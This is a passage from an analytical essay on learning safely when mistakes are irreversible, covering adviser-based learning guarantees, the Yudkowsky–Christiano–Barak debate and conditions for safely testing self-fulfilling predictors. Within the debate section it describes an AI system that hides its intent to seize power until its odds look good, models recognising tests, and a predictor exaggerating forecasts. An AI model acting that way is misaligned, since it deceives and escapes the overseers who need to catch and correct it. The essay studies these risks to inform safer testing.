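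Suppose the learner chooses A first with probability r. Over 1,000 rounds, it expects to lose 1,000(1 − r) points in the first world and 1,000r in the second. Whatever r is, at least one of these expected losses is 500 points or more. Adding rounds doesn't help, because the learner loses more with every round it spends in the trap.

Some guarantees avoid this difficulty by assuming that there are no traps. Others assume that the learner is returned to its starting point after each attempt, or judge it only by how well it does given the mistakes it has already made. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that by this last standard, a learner in a trap counts as a success, since no other action would help it now. Similarly, the radiotherapy model passed its accuracy checks after the hospital updated it to expect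 the extra deaths.

Learners with such guarantees can be especially dangerous where traps do exist. According to Kosoy, learners designed to do well in a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they sometimes act at random. For example, a learner that acts at random in 1% of rounds, with half of those actions leading into a trap, has a 99% chance of being in the trap after 1,000 rounds.

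*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) reaches a related conclusion about agents that are guaranteed to behave optimally in the long run. Because such agents must keep trying everything, they end up either destroyed or unable to reach any situation that could destroy them, unless the environment offers near-maximal rewards forever. For an advanced agent in the real world, the second outcome would also mean a huge loss of ability.

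### Asking someone who knows

Kosoy's solution is to let the learner hand some of its decisions to an adviser. The learner starts with a list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the adviser behaves, and drops any that become very unlikely. At regular intervals, it picks one of the remaining hypotheses at random, favouring likelier ones, and plans as if it were true. Before each action, the learner checks whether the adviser would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the learner takes the action, and if not, it lets the adviser act and watches.

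Kosoy proves that if the adviser never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero as the learner plans further ahead, and the learner seldom needs the adviser. If the planning horizon becomes 16 times longer, the upper limit on the total loss becomes 8 times larger, while the number of decisions handed to the adviser only doubles. The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, situations and actions.

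*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) measures the chance that a learner gets through every round without a catastrophe. This is a demanding standard, since a learner with a 99.9% chance of surviving each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The paper proves that, in general, a learner that doesn't keep asking its mentor for help at a steady rate is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid catastrophe with certainty.

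The learner can safely become independent if two further conditions hold. First, a program could learn how the mentor decides if mistakes were harmless. Second, copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is almost as safe as asking again.

In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this result to learners that also seek rewards and may never meet exactly the same situation twice. The limit on the total loss grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of dimensions in which situations can differ. If the learner can lose at most one point per round, the limit over a million rounds, ignoring constants, is about 3% of all the points for n = 1 and 53% for n = 10. The guarantee is therefore weak when situations can differ in many dimensions, unless the learner has an enormous number of rounds.

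Forecasts don't fit these conditions well. Similar forecasts can have very different effects. In the bank example, repeated correction leads from 59% down to 10%, but from 61% up to 90%. The mentor must also know which forecasts are safe to publish, and with a new type of predictor, perhaps nobody does. A cautious mentor could always advise publishing nothing, but Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the learner will do about as well as its mentor, so it would learn to publish nothing too. Kosoy's guarantee requires the mentor to have some chance of taking the best action, so it wouldn't apply to this mentor if publishing were ever best.

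### Theory first, or experiments first

If trial and error is unsafe, theory must supply some of the knowledge that tests would otherwise provide. Yudkowsky takes this view of very capable AI systems in *AGI Ruin*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He accepts that people can learn a lot from weaker systems, but he thinks that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Nobody could learn from that failure, so developers have to succeed on the "first critical try". He doesn't claim that the problem is impossible, and he thinks that with unlimited retries people would find out within a hundred years which ideas work.

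Yudkowsky also expects many problems to appear only in dangerous systems. One example is a system behaving well to deceive its developers. If this deception appears about as early as the typical problem, around half of all the problems will appear after it. Researchers could try to produce the later problems beforehand in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all of them, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work outside the laboratory.

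The predictor that becomes dangerous when s passes 0.8 supports part of this argument. It passes every test that developers run before readers trust it enough to make it dangerous, but a few lines of algebra show in advance where the danger begins and that s is the quantity to measure. Experimenters still have to measure s for real depositors, because the algebra doesn't give its value.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that developers must succeed on the critical try, but thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before it. For example, they already have small-scale models of the failures they fear, and tests of how well they understand a system that current methods don't yet pass. He also doubts that there will be a single large jump from safe systems to dangerous ones, since developers keep training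 their systems as those systems become more capable.

Christiano replies that researchers can study deception before it becomes dangerous. Failing to solve it may be fatal whatever other problems exist, but solving it would let researchers observe the later problems as well. The number of later problems therefore matters less than Yudkowsky suggests. But Christiano concedes that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving these problems, so events won't force anyone to solve them in time. He therefore expects people to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the most important questions.

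Barak likewise expects visible failures of increasing size long before one that could kill everyone. He thinks humanity will have many chances to get AI safety right, although it could waste them all. His critics reply that gradual progress doesn't remove the difference between failures people survive and those they don't.

One participant in the discussion illustrates the difficulty with an AI system whose chance of successfully seizing power rises by one percentage point a day. The system will not try until it believes its chance has reached 23%, so it does nothing until day 23. A cautious company could trick a copy of the system into believing its chance is five points higher than it is. The copy would then reveal itself by trying on day 18, but that attempt would have a real 18% chance of succeeding.

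A test realistic enough to provoke the behaviour can be nearly as dangerous as the behaviour itself. In the earlier illustration, an 18% chance of losing 1,000 means c is 180, so the company's test would be worth running only if it revealed at least 99% of faults.

Barak replies that there would be many copies of such a system, as well as rival systems from other companies. Today's systems aren't perfect at anything, so he thinks some would act too early and people would notice. Another participant, who worked with him on a paper about deceptive behaviour, disagrees because models are getting better at recognising tests and companies have reasons to train away visible misbehaviour without fixing its cause. Observed misbehaviour could then fall to zero and look like progress.

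*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that developers can adapt their methods in small steps. They only need to handle the change from about GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, then the change to GPT-5.5, and so on, so methods that worked on GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4. A commenter objects that this relies on the system doing nothing drastic before its developers update their defences.

For predictors, the value of small steps depends on whether some places adopt the predictor before others. If trust grows gradually among all readers at once, the forecast for the bank still jumps from 20% to 100% as s passes 0.8, with no mild misreport beforehand as a warning. If every newspaper uses the same predictor, the first failure may then happen everywhere. But if one town's newspaper adopts the predictor a year early, the first failure may affect only that town's bank, and the other towns can learn from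 it. Christiano and Barak's optimism is therefore more convincing where developers can stagger a release and confine the effects of a failure.

### Abstaining is also a gamble

A third position is that refusing to test or use a new predictor is also risky, because search engines, credit scores and other existing predictors will go on influencing people even if the developer of a better one abstains. Rubi and Johannes mention the flash crash, in which share prices plunged within minutes, as an example of existing systems producing self-fulfilling prophecies. They add that people can produce them without technical help, as in asset bubbles, and that excluding every machine that makes predictions wouldn't be feasible.

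In the earlier illustration, suppose that leaving the new predictor unused causes a loss of 20, because people will rely on worse ones. The value of testing first becomes 49d − 41, since the developer also loses 20 after finding a fault. Testing is then better than leaving the predictor unused if d exceeds about 0.43. At d = 0.5, testing is worth −16.5, so the developer should now run the test that was pointless before. But using the predictor untested is still worth −40.5, so the loss from leaving it unused is a reason to test it, not to release it untested.

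The argument works only if the new predictor would replace worse ones. If people would use it alongside the old ones, the old ones would do the same harm either way, and the developer should leave that harm out of the comparison. The developer should also consider that they may not be able to take back a self-fulfilling forecast once they publish it, but can usually reverse a decision to abstain if they later find a test with a higher d.

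### Conditions for a safe test

To weigh the loss from a test, c, against its benefit, the developer needs an upper limit on c that holds even if the predictor is as harmful as the developer fears. The loss should also be reversible, because small permanent losses can add up to a large one if developers repeat the test, and the usual guarantees for learning by trial and error don't apply to permanent mistakes.

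A developer can't set such a limit without knowing every path by which the answers could affect the world. Even if the developer shows a forecast to only a few test readers, one of them may pass it on to people outside the test, who can then react to it.

The test must also measure what happens without a prediction. Otherwise a self-fulfilling forecast will look like an accurate forecast of something that would have happened anyway. The most reliable method is to wait until the predictor has made each forecast, then choose at random whether to hide it, so that the predictor can't answer differently when its forecast will be hidden.

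Before they publish the first forecast, the experimenters should decide what would make them stop. Barak admits that people might explain away the failures they see, which is harder if they have already agreed on what counts as a failure. The experimenters should plan to stop if the forecasts cause harm, not only if they are inaccurate. At the bank where a 90% forecast is self-consistent, a plan to stop only when the forecasts became inaccurate would let the panic continue. The experimenters must also be able to stop in time, since depositors won't forget a forecast just because the newspaper withdraws it.

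Finally, a test is worth running only if some result could change the decision. In the illustration with d = 0.5, neither result would have led the developer to use the predictor. A test is equally pointless if the company will release the predictor whatever the result. The developer can guard against this by writing down beforehand which results would lead to release and which would not.

### A swimming pool and a bank

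Suppose a company with 20 swimming pools wants to tell its customers how likely the six o'clock session is to be crowded. The company worries that its predictor may be score-maximising and might exaggerate its forecasts to make crowding more predictable. Each day, the predictor makes a forecast for each pool, and a random draw then decides whether customers see it.

If the predictor is honest and customers ignore it, sessions with a forecast of 80% should be crowded about 80% of the time, whether or not customers saw the forecast. If the sessions with hidden forecasts are crowded only 65% of the time, the predictor is exaggerating or mistaken. If sessions with visible forecasts are crowded more often than those with hidden ones, the forecasts are changing where or when people swim. To detect a difference of six percentage points at two standard errors, the company needs about 1,100 sessions,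 which takes eight weeks.

A newspaper could try to answer a similar question about depositors by announcing that a particular bank has a 90% chance of failing. The table compares the two tests.

| Condition | Crowding forecasts at 20 pools | A forecast that a real bank will fail |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is bounded | The usual limit on admissions prevents dangerous crowding, and the company can afford to lose some ticket sales | A panic may spread to other banks |
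| The loss is reversible | The company removes the forecasts, and customers can go back to their old habits | The bank may close for good, and its loans may lose value |
| The developer knows the path of influence | The forecast appears only in the company's app, and staff don't see it | Other newspapers repeat the forecast, and people who never read it see the queue |
| The test measures what happens without a forecast | The random draw hides half the forecasts | The same bank can't both receive the forecast and go without it |
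| A stopping rule is in place | The company stops if visible forecasts raise crowding by 10 points over any two weeks | Depositors may empty the bank before anyone can intervene |
| A result would change the decision | The company drops the predictor if it exaggerates or makes crowding worse | Failure would be a strong reason to stop publishing such forecasts |

The bank test fails the first five conditions but meets the last. If the bank has a 10% chance of failing when depositors ignore the forecast and a 90% chance when the forecast is self-fulfilling, then a failure is nine times as likely in the second case. The newspaper would learn a lot from a failure, but its forecast would probably have caused it.

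The pool test is acceptable, but a good result would justify using the predictor only for pools. Forecasts may have only a weak effect on when swimmers visit, so a predictor that gives them honest forecasts may still steer frightened depositors.

Researchers can investigate parts of the banking question more safely by studying newspaper records of past runs, or by paying volunteers small sums to play depositors in a simulated bank. Neither method would show how depositors would respond to an AI predictor they had trusted for years. If a developer can't find a safe way to learn this, it should not publish the 90% forecast, even if the forecast would be correct.
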